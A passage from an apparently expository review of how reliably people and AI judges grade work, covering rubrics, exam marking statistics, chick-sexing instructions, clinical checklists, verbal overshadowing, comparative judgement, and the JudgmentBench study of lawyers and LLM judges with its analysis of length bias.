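The assessors broadly agreed that B was among the better essays and A among the worse. Essays C and D each ranked first with at least one assessor and last with another. The average rank correlation between pairs of these assessors is about 0.09, where 0 means no relation. The chemists, who marked exam answers, disagreed about as much.

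From the historians' scores, Bloxham and colleagues identified five sources of inconsistency:

1. Assessors use different criteria.
2. They use the same word for a criterion but understand it differently.
3. They share an understanding of a criterion but expect different standards on it.
4. A broad criterion such as "argument" contains several narrower ones, and assessors attend to different ones.
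5. They give the criteria different weights.

A rubric with fixed weights could in principle remove the first and last of these causes, the two that Diederich and his colleagues' five groups of readers illustrate. The other three concern whether a quality is present in a particular essay, and how strongly. More detailed wording might reduce them.

The figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent marking usually is. The researchers chose work of nearly equal quality, which is hard to rank, and a set that included failures and Firsts would have given a much higher correlation. Some assessors asked for information they would normally have, such as the level of the course, and many were used to seeing a first marker's grade. The exercise also drew out each assessor's own criteria instead of requiring a shared list. The study is good evidence that experienced people in one discipline don't automatically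 share standards, but weaker evidence about the effect of a compulsory rubric. Bloxham describes listing criteria as "only the first step", and recommends that assessors meet to compare their judgements of real work.

### Mathematics and essay subjects

The most extensive figures on subject differences come from Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), which used 16.4 million marking records from the summer 2017 exams. Nearly all the records came from answers that exam boards mix into examiners' work to check their marking. Before marking starts, one or more senior examiners give each of these answers a "definitive" mark. An examiner later marks the same answer without seeing that mark or knowing that the answer is a test.

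The researchers calculated the average difference between the two marks for each question, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences are spread. To get the standard deviation for a whole exam, they combined the questions:

SD of the total = √(SD₁² + SD₂² + … + SDₙ²)

They could then estimate the probability that a candidate gets the definitive grade, the grade that the definitive marks would produce. Suppose a grade is 10 marks wide, the standard deviation is 4 marks, and examiners are on average neither severe nor lenient. A candidate whose definitive total is in the middle of the grade has a 79 per cent chance of getting that grade. For a candidate on the boundary, the chance is about 50 per cent. Averaging these probabilities over the marks that candidates actually got gives one figure for each qualification.

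The probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of getting that grade or one next to it was above 0.95. Rhead and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of question. Mathematics papers mostly contain questions worth a few marks, with an objectively correct answer, while two examiners can both have good reasons for applying an essay's mark scheme differently.

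Part of the gap, however, arises because small errors tend to cancel out when an exam has many questions. An 80-mark exam could have twenty 4-mark questions or two 40-mark essays. If the standard deviation on every question is 20 per cent of the available marks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.6 marks for the exam with short questions and 11.3 for the essay exam. The essay exam would therefore give less consistent grades even if examiners agreed equally well on each question. The width of the grades matters too, since a small error is more likely to change a grade when the boundaries are close together.

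Examiners also agree less on individual essay questions than on short or structured ones. *Estimates of reliability of qualifications*, a summary of research on English exams, reports this difference and also finds higher agreement where the mark scheme is less subjective. Starch and Elliott's geometry teachers had no common scheme and gave very different marks, which suggests that right answers alone don't make examiners agree. Modern mathematics examiners have both right answers and detailed rules for partial credit. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but the contrast makes it plausible that written rules help most where they can specify what earns each mark.

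The English figures have attracted a lot of criticism. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the higher-education think tank HEPI, used Ofqual's chart to estimate how many candidates get the right grade in all three of their A levels. The estimate was about 81 in 100 for mathematics, further mathematics and physics, and about 20 in 100 for English language, English literature and history. Here a grade is "wrong" if it differs from the one senior examiners would have given, which is an error only if the senior examiners are right.

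Ofqual's figures are also getting old. In a SecEd article about the 2024 exams, the consultant Dennis Sherwood complained that the regulator had published the reliability of grades by subject only once, in November 2018. In a letter to a member of parliament, Ofqual (2025) still relied on its published research to say that marking is "generally good" and comparable to that in other countries. Newer statistics come from reviews of marking requested by schools. According to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reviewers found errors in 38.8 per cent of the 513,045 exam components they checked after summer 2025. Schools tend to challenge results that surprise them, so the rate for all exams could be much lower.

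### When agreement and disagreement mislead

Examiners may agree closely because of how the marking system is organised. If an exam board stops examiners whose marks stray too far from the definitive ones, the rest will agree better whether or not the definitive marks are right. If senior examiners undervalue unusual essays, well-trained examiners will learn to do the same. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that when most examiners give an answer a different mark from the definitive one, the definitive mark may be wrong. They also mention that some examiners may remember the test answers from earlier, which would make marking look more consistent than it is. In universities, a second marker who can see the first marker's grade tends to agree with it, and studies of school exams have found the same.

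Disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. According to Rhead and colleagues, more than one mark is legitimate for some essays, but exam boards record only one, the definitive mark. If that mark is 17, an examiner who gives 14 for a good reason looks the same in the data as one who gives 14 through carelessness. If the boards had recorded every defensible mark, the proportion of candidates with an acceptable grade would have been higher by an unknown amount.

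*Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement and is all the better for it* (2024), a short essay from SEDA, an association for university teaching, defends disagreement between assessors. Its author describes submitting articles to journals and receiving wholehearted praise from one reviewer and implacable opposition from another, "on entirely different grounds", though both had the journal's list of criteria. Sending the article to a third reviewer only added another perspective, and the editor still had to decide.

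This defence works better for an editor, who can read all the reviews, than for a candidate whose essay has only one examiner. If one examiner cares most about organisation and another about ideas, both may be judging well, but the candidate's grade still depends on who marks the essay. In 2026 The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. Those pupils had to take the exam again, even if some of the original marks were defensible.

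## Experiments comparing written criteria with training and overall impression

English exam boards give their examiners a mark scheme, training and supervision together, so their results can't show how much the written criteria contribute. An experiment can in principle change one of these and hold the others constant, but few have fully done so. In several experiments, the most informative result is not the main one reported.

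### A minute of instruction against years of practice

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, because males eat feed and never lay. At that age, the visible difference between the sexes is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent, the opening under the tail. Professional sexers hold the vent open and look for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they claim they often have no idea how they decide. Chick sexing therefore looks like a good example of a skill that Polanyi thought people couldn't learn from written rules.

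*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) tested whether a page of instructions could replace some of the practice needed to sex chicks. Thirty-six students and university staff who had never sexed a chick judged 18 photographs of the vent, nine of each sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading where to find the bump and how to judge its shape, which looks round, like a ball, in males and pointed or flat in females. When they judged the same photographs again in a new order, their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The other half, who received no instructions, fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals with 18 to 36 years in the job averaged 72 per cent on the same photographs.

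The novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Across the 18 photographs, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy was 0.21 before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards. In one photograph, a hollow bump looked round because of the camera angle, and all five professionals mistook the female for a male. This suggests that the professionals relied largely on the shape of the bump, whether or not they could have said so.

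This doesn't show that the novices could have done the professionals' job. The photographs came from articles on rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can vary the pressure on the vent to bring out the shape. After adjusting for how common each type is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated accuracy at 89.8 per cent for the instructed novices and 84.1 per cent for the professionals. The professionals reported a best accuracy at work of about 99.4 per cent. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they needed to be right about 97 per cent of the time to earn anything. A novice with 89.8 per cent accuracy would have owed the hatchery about $27 for every thousand chicks.

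The professionals had taken an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 per cent and about three more years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types in which the shape of the bump is hard to make out. The written rule may therefore replace much of the early training, but not the later part. Even the claim about early training needs a further test, because the researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used to test it.

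### What the expert had to supply

Biederman had studied those photographs on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference, and other psychologists he asked hadn't found it either. He then interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Carlson circled the critical area in each photograph. Once the researchers knew where to look, they noticed the contrast in shape. They sketched it for Carlson, who agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

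Carlson mainly showed them where to look. They couldn't sex a chick themselves, but they were used to describing shapes, and they came up with the rule. None of the five professionals could remember seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training, so chick sexers had worked for half a century without writing it down. In Sadler's terms, this was a criterion that nobody had yet put into words, although the sexers' own reports had suggested that doing so was impossible.

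The researchers also depended on knowing the right answers. When sexers disagree about a chick, they cut it open to check, and hatcheries kept careful records because they paid sexers by results. These checks and records showed that Carlson was an expert and not merely confident.

The clinic could try something similar. An experienced nurse could circle every sentence she expects to frighten patients, and a colleague could look for something the sentences have in common. Perhaps each one names a complication before explaining how to prevent it. New staff could then find many of these sentences without the nurse's help. But the clinic would have to ask patients whether the circled sentences frighten them, and the sentences might have nothing in common that a newcomer could look for.

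### Rubrics in the hands of untrained markers

Instructions for finding a bump are much more specific than a typical essay rubric. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) gave education and business students one of two specially prepared essays on economic globalisation. Many of the education students were already teaching. One essay was polished but didn't fully answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had added 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Each student marked their essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 90 points for organisation, content and sources, and only 10 for writing mechanics such as spelling and grammar.

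The rubric spread the marks further apart, although the researchers had expected it to bring them closer together. The standard deviation rose in all four groups, from between 10 and 13 points to between 14 and 15. With the rubric, the polished essay averaged 68 and the error-strewn one 59. Markers gave the polished essay an average of 8.7 out of 15 for its sources, although it had none.

That last result is the most telling because anyone can check whether an essay cites a source. It looks like the halo effect, with the polished style raising an unrelated score. The markers' other scores are harder to fault. For example, they gave the polished essay about 18 out of 25 for understanding the goals and implications of globalisation. A fair marker could defend that score, because the essay discusses trade, inequality between countries and unequal access to technology.

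The increase in spread is also weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. Every participant used the rubric second, and nobody marked an essay twice without it, so some of the increase may have come from marking the same essay again. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 326 participants, but its table of scores on each criterion covers 467 sets of marks and includes a score of 22 out of 15.

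In a follow-up, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 new participants, all teachers or trainee teachers, a two-hour workshop on designing and using rubrics. Each then marked one of the same two essays with the same rubric. The table compares their average scores with those of the untrained markers.

| Criterion (maximum) | Polished essay, untrained | Polished essay, trained | Error-strewn essay, untrained | Error-strewn essay, trained |
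|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 16.6 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| Argument (25) | 17.9 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.5 |
| Goals and implications (25) | 18.2 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Sources (15) | 8.7 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| Writing mechanics (10) | 7.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Total (100) | 68.2 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| Standard deviation of total | 16.0 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

The trained markers agreed more closely and put the two essays in the order the researchers intended. On the polished essay, they also distinguished between the criteria, which is the purpose of an analytic rubric. They raised the score for organisation and cut the score for sources, so the total hardly changed. On the error-strewn essay, every score rose, including the one for writing mechanics, although all 20 errors were still there. The workshop covered the biases that affect markers, and some participants may have overcorrected.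 A good impression of the content may also have raised the other scores, which would be another halo effect.

Lovorn and Rezaei conclude that training makes rubrics more reliable. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not assign people to the workshop at random, and the untrained markers included business students. They also had no group that received training without a rubric, so the workshop might have helped just as much without one.

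### Dividing the work into smaller judgements

In *Analytic or Holistic*, the Swedish researchers Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly assigned 24 teachers to two groups. Both groups graded the same four pupils, aged 12, each of whom had written four pieces in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each piece, and gave each pupil an overall grade at the end. The other 11 received all 16 pieces at once and gave only the overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the first group gave the same overall grade 66 per cent of the time (kappa 0.60), compared with 46 per cent in the second (kappa 0.41).

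The researchers call the first method analytic, but the teachers using it graded each assignment separately, not each criterion. Both groups were supposed to apply the same grading criteria, so the study doesn't compare grading with criteria to grading without them. It suggests that people agree more when they grade small pieces of work before grading the whole. The first group also had longer to get to know the pupils' writing, which might explain part of the difference.

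Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic?*, repeated the comparison with 74 teachers of English or mathematics. Agreement was again higher among those who graded each assignment, though the difference was statistically significant only in English. However, teachers who gave only an overall grade referred to the criteria more often when explaining their grades, while those who had graded each assignment often mentioned grade levels without naming any criteria. One possible reason is that a teacher who has already given a pupil a C, a C and a B can decide the final grade from those letters.

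In the 2018 study, the teachers in both groups ranked the pupils almost identically (average rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.94) and praised and criticised much the same things. Their disagreements were mostly about which grade a given level of quality deserved. But there were only four pupils, of clearly different ability, so it was easy to agree on the order.

In a newer British study, *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026), two assessors marked each of 274 undergraduate essays over four years. Every assessor gave each essay both an overall score and an analytic score, based on separate criteria, and the two scores did not differ significantly. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final grade than less experienced ones.

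We would expect the first finding if assessors make the two scores match, as some of Sadler's markers did. The second depends on who decides the final grade. If the department gives more weight to experienced assessors when two marks differ, those assessors will agree with the final grade more often even if they don't judge better.

### Checklists and clinical expertise

Medical schools have compared different kinds of rubrics more often than most other institutions because they use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, such as stitching a wound or interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner with a checklist ticks what the candidate does. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a recent comparison from Saudi Arabia, says that checklists make the examination more objective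 and reliable but often fail to capture why a candidate did badly.

The usual alternative is a global rating scale. Many of these scales score several aspects of a performance separately, such as how well a surgeon handles instruments, although the name suggests a single holistic judgement. Experiments that use such scales compare atomic criteria with a few broad ones that need more interpretation.

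In "Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales" (1998), Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings in an examination of surgical trainees by expert surgeons. Global ratings were more consistent from one station to the next and better at separating senior trainees from junior ones. Filling in a checklist as well did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

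A year later, Brian Hodges, Regehr and colleagues published "OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise". They had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each interview two actors for 15 minutes. The experienced doctors scored highest on the global ratings but lowest on the checklists, which awarded points for asking particular questions.

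One explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they see sooner which ones matter. A student who doesn't know whether a patient's headaches are serious may ask every question on the list and earn every point. The checklist may measure thoroughness accurately, but above a certain level thoroughness is a poor guide to expertise.

The study doesn't quite prove that the global ratings were right. The participants also gave diagnoses, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how often these were correct. The groups were small, and two cases may have been too easy to show a difference. But the claim that the experienced doctors performed better still depends on their experience and the examiners' opinion. Examiners can often tell a practising doctor from a student, and recognising a doctor could raise a global rating more easily than a count of questions.

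Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks in "A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales" (2015). Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either method, with an average reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Both kinds of score were usually related in similar ways to other measures, such as the candidate's level of training. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69. Examiners can also use one global scale for many tasks, while each task needs its own checklist.

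Many of the tasks in the review were physical procedures, where leaving out a step is often a mistake, but an interviewer can reach the same diagnosis in many good ways. The form of the checklist may also matter. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, both methods distinguished between levels of expertise. The researchers suggest that the checklist did well because examiners scored each item from one to five instead of ticking yes or no. Scoring this way requires some of the judgement that a checklist is meant to remove.

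In many of these comparisons, the same examiner fills in both forms. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), for instance, examiners completed the checklist first and then the global scale. High correlations between the two scores may therefore reflect the examiner's effort to be consistent.

### When giving reasons changes the judgement

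If people can judge a work well as a whole, asking them for reasons might make them judge it worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in "Thinking Too Much" (1991) with five strawberry jams, whose rankings by trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* ranged from 1st to 44th. Students tasted the jams and rated how much they liked them. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

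Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know what causes their preferences. When they have to give reasons, they think of ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to fit. A student might call a jam too lumpy and mark it down, even though the lumps didn't bother her when she ate it.

This experiment shows that when untrained students make up their own criteria on the spot, those criteria can lead them away from the verdict of trained judges with a fixed list. It isn't evidence against rubrics, because the *Consumer Reports* tasters, whose ranking served as the standard, had themselves scored the jams on 16 characteristics such as sweetness and aroma. The students were also reporting what they liked, and preferring the jam ranked 44th isn't an error.

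The second experiment in the same paper is closer to analytic marking. Students chose university courses after reading information about them. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated how every item of information affected their choice. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating every item makes the options look more alike, because most have something in their favour. Scoring twelve criteria one by one could make pieces of work look more alike to a marker in the same way, but as in the first experiment, nobody had trained the students or told them which items mattered.

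"The Misremembrance of Wines Past" (1996), by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, reports an experiment comparing wine drinkers with different levels of experience and training. Participants tasted a red wine, then either described it in words or did an unrelated task, and finally tried to pick out the same wine from several. Describing the wine made regular drinkers without training worse at recognising it, but did not harm recognition among people who rarely drank wine or trained experts. The researchers argue that regular drinkers can taste differences they have no words for, so their descriptions distort what they remember. They suggest that beginners have little perceptual skill to disrupt, and that experts have the words to describe what they taste.

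If this is right, having to explain their marks is most likely to harm the judgement of people with intermediate experience. A nurse with two years' experience may sense that a page is frightening before she can say why, and if she has to give a reason on a form, she could settle on a worse one. But the wine drinkers were asked to recognise a wine, which has a correct answer, not to judge its quality. Nobody has shown that the same people would grade wine less well after describing it.

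Researchers have tested the general effect, called verbal overshadowing, more thoroughly on memory for faces. In Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler's original 1990 study, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Of those who then described the robber, 38 per cent identified him in a line-up, compared with 64 per cent of those who did not. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment under a plan fixed in advance. Writing the description about 20 minutes after the video, shortly before the line-up, lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. When participants wrote it straight after the video and then waited before the line-up, the drop was only 4 points. The effect is therefore real for faces, but it is smaller than the first study indicated and depends on timing. The jam and wine studies do not appear to have been replicated on that scale, and both used few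 people by current standards.

McMackin and Slovic found in "When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?" (2000) that whether giving reasons harms judgement depends on the task. It made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. People can estimate a river's length from things they know, such as the width of a continent, but they have less to reason from when predicting an advertisement's appeal.

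### One feature or many

The tasks differ in how many features a judge has to notice and in whether anyone can check the verdict independently.

| Task | Features that matter | Independent check on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sexing a chick | Usually one, the shape of the bump | The bird's internal organs |
| Recognising a wine | Many, in combination | The experimenter knows which wine it was |
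| Interviewing a patient | Many, depending on earlier answers | The correct diagnosis, for part of the skill |
| Marking an essay | Many, in combination | None for the total |
| Rating a jam | Many, in combination | None, beyond a panel's opinion |

Written instructions helped novices most in the first task. In tasks where many features matter in combination, the results were mixed or poor, and the people who did well usually had training. Words did not always help even when a task had a correct answer, as in the wine drinkers' task, where some people did worse after putting the taste into words.

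The studies in this comparison differ in many other ways, including the quality of their written criteria. The missing citations don't fit this comparison well, because whether an essay cites anything is a single feature with a definite answer, yet untrained markers with a rubric still got it wrong. The chick instructions described where to look and what shape to expect, while the essay rubric gave only a heading and a maximum of 15 points. An atomic criterion such as "Does the essay name at least one source?" would probably have prevented most of those mistakes. Rewriting "understanding and synthesis of argument" in that way would require first finding a feature that good arguments share and weak ones lack, and there is no independent way to confirm that feature, as there is with a chick's sex, which can be checked by dissection.

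## Studies of comparative judgement, which needs no scoring criteria

If scoring an essay on separate criteria is so hard, examiners could compare essays instead. In comparative judgement, assessors repeatedly choose the better of two works, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. Nobody has to write down what makes a work good or how much each feature counts.

Comparative judgement goes back to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published "A Law of Comparative Judgment" in 1927. He assumed that people are consistent when they compare two things but not when they judge one by itself. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give the example of weight. People's estimates of how heavy an object is vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Similarly, a nurse may not know whether the tone of a page deserves a 2 or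 a 3, but still find it easy to say which of two pages is more reassuring.

In education, researchers first used the method to check whether standards differed between exam boards or changed over time. Senior examiners compared scripts on paper, which kept the studies small. Now that assessors can compare scripts online, schools also use the method to grade pupils' work.

The assessors do get one broad criterion, such as "the better writing", but according to Jones and Davies they usually need no training. They don't have to agree on what a score of 3 means, so a severe assessor and a lenient one can make the same choices. The Swedish teachers in the previous section, who ranked four pupils almost identically but gave them different grades, would probably have agreed well as comparative judges. But the method can't make people agree about which work is better. The psychologists in Bloxham's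 study, who ranked the same essay first and last, would still have disagreed.

### From choices to a scale

Most studies use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each work a quality value and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their values, a and b:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

Here e is about 2.718. In an example from Jones and Davies, A has a value of 1.65 and B has a value of −0.72. The difference is 2.37 and e^2.37 is about 10.7, so assessors should choose A with probability 10.7 ÷ 11.7 = 0.91. If B's value were 1.54, the probability would be 0.53.

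In practice, judges make their choices first, and a program then searches for the values that make those choices most probable. A work's value depends on how many comparisons it wins and how strong its opponents are. A common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are works. A hundred essays would need 1,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and each essay would appear in about 20 of them.

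The program also calculates a standard error for each value, which shows how precise it is:

standard error = 1 ÷ √(sum of p(1 − p) over the work's comparisons)

Here p is the probability that the work wins a particular comparison. An even match adds 0.25 to the sum and the 0.91 match above adds 0.08, so close contests are more informative. The usual reliability figure, scale separation reliability (SSR), compares the errors with the spread of the values:

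SSR = (variance of the values − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the values

If each comparison adds 0.1 on average to the statistical information about a work's value, the standard error is 1 after ten comparisons per work. The values typically have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so their variance is 6.25 and the scale separation reliability (SSR) is (6.25 − 1) ÷ 6.25 = 0.84. With ten more comparisons per work and the same spread, SSR rises to 0.92.

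Researchers can also split the assessors into two random groups, calculate a set of values from each, and correlate the two sets. This correlation is easier to interpret because it estimates how similar the ranking would be with different assessors of the same kind.

### How reliable the rankings are

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments. Reliability was generally high but varied a lot. A reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Assessments by experts or by students' peers were more likely than those by novices to reach the point where further comparisons added little.

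Later researchers disagree about how many comparisons are enough. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found that ten per work were generally enough across 101 datasets, but recommended requiring an SSR of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) used simulations and recommended 41 per work, but warned that this figure depends partly on how the simulations were set up.

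*Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, mentions a review in which SSR ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and describes this as higher than examiners usually achieve. It also gives a likely reason, which is that many examiners judge each piece of work. Averaging several examiners' ordinary marks also raises reliability. If the marks of two examiners correlate at 0.6, a standard formula predicts that the average of ten examiners' marks will have a reliability of (10 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 0.94. To show that comparing is better than marking, a study would have to give both methods the same amount of examiners' time.

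Some of the highest reliability figures also come from adaptive comparative judgement, in which a program pairs works based on the choices so far, to avoid uninformative comparisons between very good and very bad work. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged this way by 23 teachers and examiners.

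Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate SSR. According to *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, a summary of his work, SSR can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random, which is high enough to pass the usual test of reliability.

This can happen, for example, when an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck and the program then pairs it mostly with other winners. It is rarely compared with the weaker essays that might have beaten it, so its value stays too high. The values of unlucky essays stay too low for the same reason. This spreads the values out, and the SSR formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

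Bramley and a colleague later measured the inflation using GCSE English essays. The adaptive assessment had a reported reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after they corrected for the inflated spread. A non-adaptive assessment had a reliability of only 0.72, but its values correlated slightly better with other measures of the pupils. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments, which pair works with similar results so far, can also exaggerate the bias, and that current statistical corrections don't deal with it. Jones and Davies advise pairing works at random.

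### JudgmentBench: lawyers use both methods

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparative judgement against rubrics with practising lawyers. The 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or outlining a reply brief, came from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for what an answer should contain and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

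To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality didn't depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, each alternated between the methods, scoring three answers to one task with the rubric and comparing three answers to the next in pairs. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

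| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Agreement of individual judgements with the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Individual lawyers were less accurate than the pooled figure of 0.908 suggests. Their choices matched the intended order only two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 choices on average. If 17 people each have a two-thirds chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time.

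Pooling lawyers' rubric scores helps only if the rubric favours the better answers. Otherwise, adding lawyers gives a more precise estimate of the wrong order. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, answers from different levels received the same points. A criterion such as "mentions the filing deadline" would give the same points to a memo that only mentions the deadline and one that also explains what happens if the client misses it. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

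In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) raises three objections to the comparison. The researchers produced the levels by prompting, which changed all six qualities together. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at recording this.

Yang and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They generated answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others, such as precise but incomplete ones, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. It matched the intended order 58 per cent of the time when it compared the answers and 45 per cent when it used the rubric. However, no lawyers judged these mixed answers.

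The researchers examined 84 rubric items and found that 67 concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. The rubrics were therefore relevant to the intended differences, but they might have measured depth or nuance poorly, and better rubrics could have done better.

The third objection limits how far the result applies. Suppose one memo deals competently with five legal issues and another deals brilliantly with three. A lawyer comparing them might prefer the brilliant one, and only a list of the issues would show that it gave the client no advice on two of them. JudgmentBench gives good evidence that these rubrics missed differences lawyers noticed when comparing answers, but it isn't a general test of rubrics against comparison.

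### Quality or length?

The lawyers may have been responding to length rather than quality. In 99.3 per cent of the pairs, the answer that was meant to be better was also longer, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. The lawyers chose the shorter answer about a third of the time, so they weren't judging by length alone, but the main result can't be used to tell how much length influenced them.

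Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

The researchers estimate the contribution of length with two equations:

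preference before = 50% + Q + L

preference after = 50% + Q − L

L is the advantage associated with length, and Q is the advantage from everything else. Solving the equations gives an L of 13.3 percentage points and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 94 per cent.

This doesn't prove the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may discuss an exception that the shorter one leaves out, and the longer version of a weaker answer may have been better than the original. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers would need pairs in which the extra words add no content.

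The most experienced lawyers matched the intended order least. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed with it in 55.7 per cent of comparisons, and those with three years or less in 74.6 per cent. We might expect the opposite if choosing well took trained perception. Experienced lawyers may be less impressed by length, or may value things that the prompts didn't vary. The difference may also be chance, because there were only seven lawyers in the first group and three in the second.

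Eight LLM judges also did better when comparing pairs than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89 per cent of comparisons, well above the lawyers' rate, and in 46.5 per cent of rubric judgements. Length alone predicts the intended order almost perfectly, so the model's higher rate than the lawyers' doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work.

### What agreement without criteria shows

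No More Marking, a British company, runs comparative judgement assessments for schools and has added AI judges. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that when two people judge which of two pieces of creative writing is better, they agree about 85 per cent of the time, and that the company's AI judges agree with people 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Christodoulou is the company's director of education and Wheadon is its chief executive, and their article invites schools to try the AI judges with free credits. Because they have an interest in these figures, independent researchers should check them.

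Agreement of 85 per cent is hard to interpret unless we know how much the paired essays differed in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if assessors choose the better of two essays with probability 0.91, two assessors make the same choice with probability 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.84. If the essays are equally good, the assessors agree half the time. A company that pairs strong writers with weak ones will therefore report higher agreement than one that pairs similar writers, even with the same assessors. Comparing 85 with 82–83 per cent is more informative, provided that the gaps in quality between paired essays were similar for both figures.

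The figures also don't show what the agreement between people and models is based on. Christodoulou and Wheadon offer further evidence that the AI judges measure more than essay length. The AI scores rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research on writing would predict. But older children also tend to write more, so scores based on length might rise too.

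Christodoulou also reads the pieces on which people and AI disagree most, and finds that many of the disagreements come from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This helps find human mistakes, but it can't reveal a bias that people and the AI share. If both prefer a long, polished essay to a short, original one, the pair won't appear among the disagreements. The company has people make 10 per cent of the judgements, so that a person sees every piece twice. That would help it notice if the AI began to differ from people, but reversing the lengths, as in JudgmentBench, is a better test for a shared preference.

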